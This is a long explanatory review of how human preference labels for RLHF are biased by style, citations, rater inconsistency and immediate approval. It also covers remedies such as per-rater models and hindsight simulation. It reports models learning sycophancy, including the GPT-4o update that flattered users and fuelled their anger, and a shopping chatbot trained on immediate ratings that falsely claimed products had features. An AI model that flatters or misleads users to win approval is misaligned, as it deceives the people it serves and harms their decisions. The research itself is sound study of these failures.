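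The raters may have missed the factual errors, because a false date, unlike a grammatical mistake, can't be spotted from the sentence alone. Or they may have noticed the errors but cared less about them. That would sometimes be reasonable, because an answer with one wrong detail can be more useful than one too short to help. A single overall choice doesn't show which explanation is right.

Wu and Aji also had raters compare answers on several dimensions separately, then used Elo, a scoring system from chess, to give each answer a rating for each dimension instead of one overall. If raters had been noticing factual errors but giving them little weight, asking about accuracy separately should have brought those errors out. This did improve the judgments made by language models, particularly on factual accuracy, but it did not significantly improve those made by crowdworkers.

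The crowdworkers, then, more likely failed to notice the errors or let the quality of the writing influence their accuracy ratings, though the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, a separate accuracy rating can have the same bias as an overall choice.

### Citations as a cue

Citations are an unusual cue because they also let the rater check the claim. But opening ten citations takes much longer than noticing them.

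Ordinary users seem to reward citations whether or not they support the text. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web, through a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena site. Using the same kind of regression as style control, it found that responses with more citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

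Miroyan and colleagues stress that these figures are correlational. A response that makes many claims will often contain more citations of both kinds, and users may be rewarding its thoroughness. Still, the gap between 0.285 and 0.273 would probably be wider if many users were opening the links.

Experts show a different pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two sets of comparisons between answers to scientific questions. The first was 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, with votes from 102 researchers, and the second was 169 from ResearchQA, with votes from a group of 31 PhD-level annotators. Raters in both sets could consult the cited sources.

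Hou and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which extend the regressions behind style control:

log-odds(A wins) = fixed effects + random effects

The fixed effects estimate the average association between winning and a difference in each feature, such as the number of citations. The random effects allow for differences between groups of comparisons. In the SciArena analysis, for instance, one language model can be stronger than another, and length can matter more in one subject than in another. The regression assumes that each set of group differences follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The random effects help keep a strong model's general advantage from being attributed to its citations.

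The regression separates the number of citations from their diversity, which Hou and colleagues measure by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a response's citations that go to source i. A response that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. A response that cites one paper three times and another once also has four citations, but its diversity is only 0.81.

The table gives the estimated change in A's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead over B on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

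| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content the other response lacks | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

The experts favoured a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total. In ResearchQA they also penalised responses whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, which can be a sign that the model invented a source.

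This doesn't directly contradict the Search Arena result, because scientists and the general public ask different questions and the two analyses measure different things. Miroyan and colleagues describe their finding as a preference for responses that cite more sources, which might appear partly as a preference for diversity in Hou's regression.

The large ResearchQA estimates need some caution, partly because they come from a small number of comparisons. In addition, every pair compared a GPT-4.1 mini response with a Gemini 2.5 Flash response, and the regression does not control for which model wrote which. If raters preferred one model for reasons other than length, and that model also wrote longer answers, the estimated effect of length would include some of that preference.

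Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment, using four language models as judges instead of people. In each ResearchQA pair, they altered one response's reference list and left the answer unchanged. They changed the publication years to future years or incorrect past years, shuffled the words in each title, or swapped web addresses between references.

Changing the years or scrambling the titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer the altered response. Swapping the addresses, which would send a reader to the wrong paper, reduced that preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. All four penalised incorrect past years more than future years, even though a paper cannot have been published in the future. The judges could not open the sources, and Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges were assessing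 the citations' validity. The evidence for human experts is still correlational.

### When a cue is a good guide

Relying on cues is often sensible. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) points out that too few citations make it harder for users to verify claims, so a rater has a reason to prefer a well-cited answer before opening any of the links. Confident wording is also a useful cue if the model uses it mainly when its answers are right.

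Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It sounds confident in 63 of its correct answers and 9 of its wrong ones, and it hedges in the rest. A confident answer is then right 87.5% of the time and a hedged one only 25% of the time, so a rater who knows nothing about the subject would have good reason to trust the tone.

An authoritative tone or a citation stops being a good guide to accuracy when a model can produce it without the knowledge or evidence that normally goes with it. In Hosking's experiment, one sentence of instruction was enough to make a model sound authoritative. A model can also attach a citation without finding a page that supports the claim. Training on preference labels makes this more likely if raters reward citations and rarely open them. The experts' dislike of mismatched references suggests that raters who check even occasionally would penalize some unsupported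 citations.

Raters also don't always use the cues that would help them. In a small sample, Hosking's experts found fewer factual errors in the complex responses than in the simple ones, but the crowdworkers' ratings hardly reflected this difference.

Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but always sounds confident. A rater who goes by tone sees no difference on the 72 questions where the first model also sounded confident. On the other 28, the rater always picks the second model's answer, and 21 of those answers are wrong. The labels therefore favour the second model, although the two are equally accurate.

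## Differences between raters and within one rater

A confident tone tends to push raters in the same direction, but other influences on preference labels differ between raters or change within one rater over time. When two raters label the same pair differently, the labels alone don't show why. One rater may have a habit, such as clicking "tie" to avoid hard decisions. The two may also interpret "helpful" differently or have different tastes. Or one may have had no preference and clicked something because the interface required an answer.

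A developer can tell these apart only if the same rater judges the same material more than once. Suppose a rater judges some close pairs, then judges them again weeks later, sometimes in the original order and sometimes with the responses swapped. The table shows how often an idealised rater would choose the same response again.

| What lies behind the choice | Same order | Order swapped | What else would help |
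|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of picking the left response | 100% | 0% | – |
| Different reading of the criterion | 100% | 100% | Spell out the criterion; the choice may change |
| Stable taste | 100% | 100% | Spell out the criterion; the choice should stay the same |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | Offer a "no preference" option |

If comparisons are repeated with the responses in the original order, a rater who always picks the left one will look perfectly reliable. Swapping the order exposes this habit, but it can't distinguish a rater's taste from a different reading of the criterion, because both produce the same choice every time. To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters, or testing whether groups who otherwise judge alike answer a particular item differently. Even a stable taste may change once the rater learns how the advice turned out.

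A rater may pick the left response only when they have no preference, so a habit and an absent preference often occur together. Individual raters are also hard to diagnose from a few repeated comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater. With 20, someone choosing at random would repeat about half their choices, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to distinguish guessing from near-perfect consistency, but not 80% consistency from 90%.

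### Scores that change for the same response

Ghafouri and colleagues take from survey research the idea that people can answer a question without having a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many respondents had no settled opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may change with the wording of the question or the day it is asked.

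To look for both kinds of difference in data used for RLHF, the researchers examined PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. In both datasets, one person sometimes rated very similar items, which is rare in preference data. The researchers found similar pairs by comparing the prompts' embeddings, or numerical representations of meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

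By this standard, 19.9% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had both identical prompts and identical responses, and a rater may have good reason to score two different responses differently. In a much larger count of 43,933 pairs, reported in an appendix, the rate was 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

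The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The researchers sorted these cases by the most likely explanation:

| Explanation | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
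| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | The model repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agrees with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The same person could reasonably find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another. The scores for the greeting are harder to explain. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no plausible preference could produce scores across the whole scale, but the rater may have consistently thought the greeting was fine without knowing what number to give it, which would be a problem with the rating scale.

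These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for differing by at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, although Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about value judgments.

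PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

| Prompts | Mean score, version A | Mean score, version B | Scores more than 30 points apart |
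|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Large swings were about equally common for the reactor and the app. On average, swings in opposite directions nearly cancelled out for the app but left a gap of 15 points for the reactor. Adding more raters would not remove that gap, though some of it may be justified, since "ignoring alarms" arguably describes something more reckless than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the data can't show how much of the swing comes from the wording and how much would have happened anyway.

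### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency differently here:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

A harm theme is a topic such as self-harm or privacy. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. Most raters were below 1, so their scores varied less within a theme. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless.

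The detailed results don't show where the 18.6% comes from. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since removing the consistent raters also changed labels, some of the changes probably come from using a different panel and not from removing bad data.

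The ratio may also penalise careful reading. A rater who scores a mild description of animal cruelty 40 and a graphic one 90 has higher variance within that theme than a rater who scores both 90, but the first rater may be making a distinction that the second missed. The 13-point gap between the two halves therefore doesn't show that the stricter raters had more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

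All these figures describe scores for single items, so they are a poor guide to how often pairwise labels would flip. A rater who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still choose the same response from each pair. But stable scores don't guarantee stable choices. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating.

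Raters can also give pairwise labels without having a preference, and these cases may be harder to spot. Scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting look odd when compared, but a forced choice between two equally good greetings produces a label that looks like any other.

### Disagreement about length

Many disagreements between raters have more ordinary explanations. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 about 12,000 with three to five. MultiPref's raters compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers used the difference between the scores as the preference.

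The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Four concern refusals, including whether the model should have refused, and the table shows the other six. The percentages overlap because one disagreement can have several causes.

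| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement between raters in both datasets. In one pair, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Raters may favour longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

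An average preference for length can hide a minority of raters who prefer shorter responses. For example, an average weight of about 0.25 on length could mean that every rater gives it 0.25, or that 70% give it 0.5 and the other 30% give it −0.33. A single correction based on the average would suit all the raters in the first case, but in the second it would be too small for the 70% and in the wrong direction for the 30%.

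Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes, which their evidence partly supports. The causes they identified are plausible, and three of the researchers agreed moderately well when they independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But they inferred the causes from the responses. A rater who chose the short necklace answer may always prefer short answers, or may have been in a hurry that day. With only one judgment per rater on each pair, we can't distinguish a stable taste from a preference constructed on the spot.

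On ambiguous tasks, raters could disagree because they read the request differently, even if they shared the same taste. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

### An offset and a slope for each rater

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats every rater as interchangeable. A hierarchical version keeps one set of scores for the responses but gives each rater two parameters of their own:

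P(rater a picks i over j) = σ(γ_a + α_a × (β_i − β_j))

As before, β_i and β_j are the scores of the two responses, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. A positive offset γ_a makes rater a more likely to pick i regardless of the scores. If i is always the response on the left, this is a habit of choosing the left. An offset of 0.4 gives the left response a 60% chance when the scores are equal.

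The slope α_a measures how sharply the rater separates good responses from bad ones. Suppose response i scores 0.5 above response j and the offset is zero. A rater with a slope of 2 picks i 73% of the time, while a rater with a slope of 0.5 picks it 56% of the time. A low slope can mean that the rater is careless or is judging something other than what the shared scores measure.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used this model for MENTAT, a dataset about decisions in psychiatric care. Some of its questions have no single right answer, such as how urgently to treat a patient or how to document a visit. Eight clinicians rated the five possible answers to each of 57 such questions on sliders from 0 to 100, producing 657 sets of ratings. The researchers turned each set into pairwise comparisons, treating any higher score as a win and discarding ties. This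 removes differences in how clinicians use the scale, because scoring every answer lower doesn't change the order of the answers.

The fitting procedure chooses the β, γ and α values that make the observed comparisons most likely, with a penalty that pulls each offset towards 0 and each slope towards 1. It also keeps offsets between −3 and 3 and slopes between 0.5 and 2, so that it can't fit contradictory data by giving one clinician an extreme value. The final labels use only the β values. Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, since some experts are stricter than others, and they want to smooth the data without erasing those differences.

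As a rough check, Lamparth and colleagues looked at where each model ranked the answer that the question's writer considered best. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three of five, while the ordinary model sometimes ranked it lower. They acknowledge that this is not an ideal test, since one purpose of the ratings was to capture disagreement with the writer.

If i and j swap places in the formula, the probabilities before and after the swap add up to 1 only if the offset is zero or changes sign. The offset therefore has a clear meaning only if a fixed rule, such as position on the screen, determines which response is i. All eight clinicians had positive offsets, which Lamparth and colleagues interpreted as a tendency to favour one answer over all the others. Whether that interpretation is right depends on how the procedure ordered each pair.

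Two parameters per rater also can't represent every difference between raters. If most raters like detail and one likes brevity, no offset or slope will turn the majority's scores into that rater's scores. The model would need a separate weight on length for each rater, and developers can learn such weights from features they discover in the data.

### One prolific rater

Differences between raters matter more when a few people supply most of the labels. Suppose a developer compares models X and Y using 1,000 labels. Thirty raters give 20 labels each, and each picks X 11 times, or 55% of the time. One rater gives the other 400 labels and picks X only 30% of the time, because this rater reads "helpful" as "detailed" and Y's responses are more detailed.

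| Method | X's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Thirty ordinary raters | 330 of 600 (55%) |
| Prolific rater | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All labels pooled | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Every rater counted equally | 54.2% |

In the pooled data, Y wins 55% of comparisons even though 30 of the 31 raters favour X. If the developer treats the 1,000 labels as independent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and Y's lead looks statistically significant. Shuffling the order of the responses wouldn't correct this, because the prolific rater is reacting to detail, not position.

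Giving each rater an offset largely fixes this. Here X is i in every comparison and all the slopes are 1. With a light penalty on the offsets, the model estimates X's lead at about 0.17, the average of the 31 raters' log-odds. This corresponds to a win rate of 54.2%. The prolific rater's estimated offset is about −1.0.

But rater effects only correct for differences between raters. If all 31 read "helpful" as "detailed", that shared habit would still affect Y's score. Rater effects also can't show who is right. If the developer wanted detailed answers, the prolific rater was the only one following the brief.

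How likely this is depends on how developers divide the work. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and MENTAT's ambiguous questions had eight raters. Whether one person did a quarter of the labelling can't be determined from these totals, only from a record of who gave each label. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, a widely used collection of pairwise labels, has only one rater per pair, so no second label can offset that rater's habit on the same pair.

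In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models performed better when they also received an identifier for the worker, and they could recognise the most productive workers from their examples. The models often did worse on examples from workers who had written none of the training data.

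Those crowdworkers wrote text, which reveals much more about a person's habits than a choice between two responses, so the effect may be weaker in preference data. The same test would still be useful. If a developer holds out pairs but not raters, a reward model that has learned one prolific rater's habits will score well on that rater's other labels. Testing the model on raters who gave no training labels would expose this, unless they share those habits.

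### How raters read the responses

Labels record a rater's judgment but not how the rater reached it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded that process by blurring the text and having raters reveal it with the mouse as they read. They recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs each. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

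Raters often did not finish reading the responses. They skipped more words near the end of a response than at the beginning, and more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. They may have recognised the worse response early, in which case reading on would have changed little. But a response with its most important warning in the last sentence could lose because the rater never reached the warning.

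Raters also returned to earlier text in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were confirming their choice rather than checking whether the other response was worse.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two responses. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both groups read almost the same share of the words, so skimming doesn't explain the disagreement here.

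The mouse-tracking records could help explain why two raters disagree. If both went back and forth between the responses before choosing differently, the pair was probably close for both of them. If both read everything and then chose quickly, it is more likely that they have different tastes or interpret the criterion differently. However, the interface was unusual, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

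### Response times and the strength of a preference

The time a rater takes to choose may indicate how strong the preference was, which the label doesn't record. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Comparing times across raters would be misleading because some people read faster than others. ResponseRank therefore compares choices only within groups where a given time should indicate roughly the same strength of preference, such as all of one rater's choices, or only those between texts of similar complexity.

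Within each group, the method ranks the choices from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For two choices with gaps s₁ (the faster) and s₂ (the slower), the model maximises

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The first fraction is the probability that the faster choice ranks first, and the second is the probability that the slower one ranks second. The 1 in each denominator represents a reference item with a gap of zero, which always ranks last. Including it pushes the model toward positive gaps, so that the chosen response scores higher in each pair.

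If one set of scores assigns the faster choice a gap of 1.5 and the slower one a gap of 0.5, the formula gives 0.39. If the gaps are swapped, it gives 0.19, even though both sets of scores predict both choices correctly. With a single choice in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix in labels with no recorded time.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary model's performance with 61–83% of the data. In their test on language-model data, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between raters as a sign of strong preference, so the result doesn't show that real response times would help. PreferRead offers only weak support for using real response times. Raters who disagreed took 7% longer per word, which fits the idea that close calls take longer, but differences between the texts could easily hide an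 effect that small.

A fast choice is also ambiguous. ResponseRank treats it as a strong preference, whereas de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging abnormally fast reading as possible low-quality work. Both could be right for different raters. A rater who clicks through without reading would produce the same fast choices that ResponseRank counts as strongest. Before using speed to measure preference strength, a developer would therefore need to check that the rater's quick choices are stable, for example by repeating some pairs.

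### Order and the rater's state

Evidence is mixed on whether the order of responses affects raters' choices. de Langis and colleagues found no overall bias towards the first or second response (p = 0.593). With nearly 3,000 choices, they would probably have detected a shift of three percentage points or more. Arena found a bias towards the left-hand response in the comparisons it inserted into ordinary chats. The results may differ because Arena's users had come to chat, whereas PreferRead's raters were told to read both responses carefully.

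An overall result of zero can also hide individual habits. If half the raters favour the left and half favour the right, their habits cancel out in the average. Ten choices per person are too few to tell whether a rater has such a habit, because the standard error for one rater is about 16 percentage points.

These results may not apply to spoken responses. A reader can look back and forth between two texts, but a listener has to remember the first recording while judging the second. Developers who collect preferences between audio clips would need to measure order effects separately, by playing the same pair to raters in both orders.

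A rater's state could also change between sessions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesized in July 2026 that stress shifts raters' choices, but this is still untested. If they are correct, the choices of raters who live through the same stressful event could shift together.

Repeated pairs could test whether stress shifts a rater's preferences, but the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs during a calm week and again during a stressful one, and changes 8 choices. If four changes favour the more reassuring response and four go the other way, the rater may just have weak preferences. If all eight favour the more reassuring response, stress is a plausible explanation, although anything else that changed between the two weeks could have caused the same shift. A control group that judged the pairs twice in calm weeks would help to rule out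 the effect of repetition.

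## Immediate approval and later judgment

A rater may choose a response sincerely, stand by the choice the next day, and reverse it only after learning how the advice turned out. Such a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the original preference was weak. Preference labels rarely capture it because they record immediate approval, the rater's judgment on first reading. This is a confound when the developer wants to know which response would help.

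Suppose a woman has found a used car she loves and asks a chatbot whether to pay for an inspection. Response A tells her that she has clearly done her homework and should trust her instincts. Response B tells her that this model has a history of gearbox trouble and that a £150 inspection would find it. Both are short and plainly written. She understands both and notices that A doesn't mention the gearbox, but picks A anyway because she wants the car and B is disappointing. Two months later the gearbox fails, the repair costs £1,800, and she wishes she had listened to B.

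Style control could not correct her label, because the responses have the same length and formatting. A friendlier version of B would still have told her something she didn't want to hear. She had the facts right, including the risk, but gave the risk less weight than how she felt that afternoon.

In other cases, immediate approval rests on a false belief. If A had included the false claim that the gearbox was reliable, she might have picked A because she expected the car to run well. Showing raters what happens next could correct a false belief, but a rater who already knows the risk may ignore the warning again.

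### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To find out whether preference labels reward this, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a regression:

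log-odds(A chosen) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters appear to give the feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. These two features conflict only when the user is wrong. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer truthful responses but sometimes chose a convincingly written one that confirmed a user's mistake.

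The regression can't show how often raters reward unwarranted agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user) and classify the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or something else.

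The table shows how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

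Many pairs were ties, from 40% in Helpful-Harmless to 70% in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Where the responses differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and so teach it to models. They also cite an earlier analysis of four datasets that found significant but small differences.

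The Chatbot Arena results for invalid moral claims, such as those of a user who is in the wrong in a quarrel, are harder to dismiss. Voters favoured agreement most on these claims. Arena's voters ask their own questions, while the Helpful-Harmless crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. People may want reassurance more when the quarrel is their own. Consistent with this, Arena's gap grew from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the gap in Helpful-Harmless shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

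However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models, and these figures don't control for length or for which model wrote each response. A category in the table could contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give it a margin of error of more than ten points.

Even a modest preference for agreement matters, because training on the labels can amplify it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

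OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

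Before launch, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this decision was wrong.

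By Sunday 27 April, early use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

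A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another, so the user may have been satisfied with a blunter one too. The data also come only from users who bother to click. OpenAI's trials with users can also include side-by-side preferences, but it did not publish those results separately, so we can't tell whether people would have picked the flattering responses over the old model's. OpenAI also did not explain what made up the primary reward signal. If that signal relied on pairwise labels, those labels may have been limiting the flattery.

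The episode does show that users' approval can be a poor basis for a launch decision. Data from Anthropic's chatbot also suggest this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that the user is being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they studied. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

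Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them, and told it that the words weren't really theirs. But the study doesn't show that these were the users who had clicked thumbs-up. The researchers also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot rather than a passing one.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which suggests that sycophantic responses can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues. According to its title, sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. A preference label collected on first reading would not capture either effect.

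### Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation

One way to get a better-informed judgment is to show raters a likely outcome before they choose. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and they define two values that a rater might be estimating:

foresight value = average U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average U, given what a separate simulator predicts

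Here U is the user's utility, or how well things turn out for them over time. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, provided the simulator makes its predictions without access to what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations. In the shopping task, training data came from simulated customers:

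1. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features and the customer can't.
2. The customer buys a product or leaves without one.
3. The simulator generates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator compares two such interactions, with their outcomes, and picks the better one.
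5. The researchers train the chatbot on these labels with standard methods.

The control version skips the third step. In both versions, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the evaluator. The researchers scored true utility as −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

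When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on immediate judgments, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on judgments made after a simulated outcome gave a true utility of 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with two versions of a different model, Llama 3 8B. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot and made a decision. They rated the chatbot straight away, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

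| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the chatbots almost identically before the outcome, even though one was much worse. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can fail to reflect a large difference in usefulness, though the task made that likely because participants could not check the chatbot's claims. A real shopper could read the product page.

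The study also did not test whether human raters would give better labels after seeing a simulated outcome. People judged the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied the training labels. Because the bad chatbot misled customers about hidden facts, the result provides little evidence about the woman with the car, who knew about the gearbox and chose reassurance.

### What depends on the simulator

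Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to mislead, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. When they replaced the 70B simulator with the chatbot's own 7B model, true utility fell only a little, from 0.18 to 0.12.

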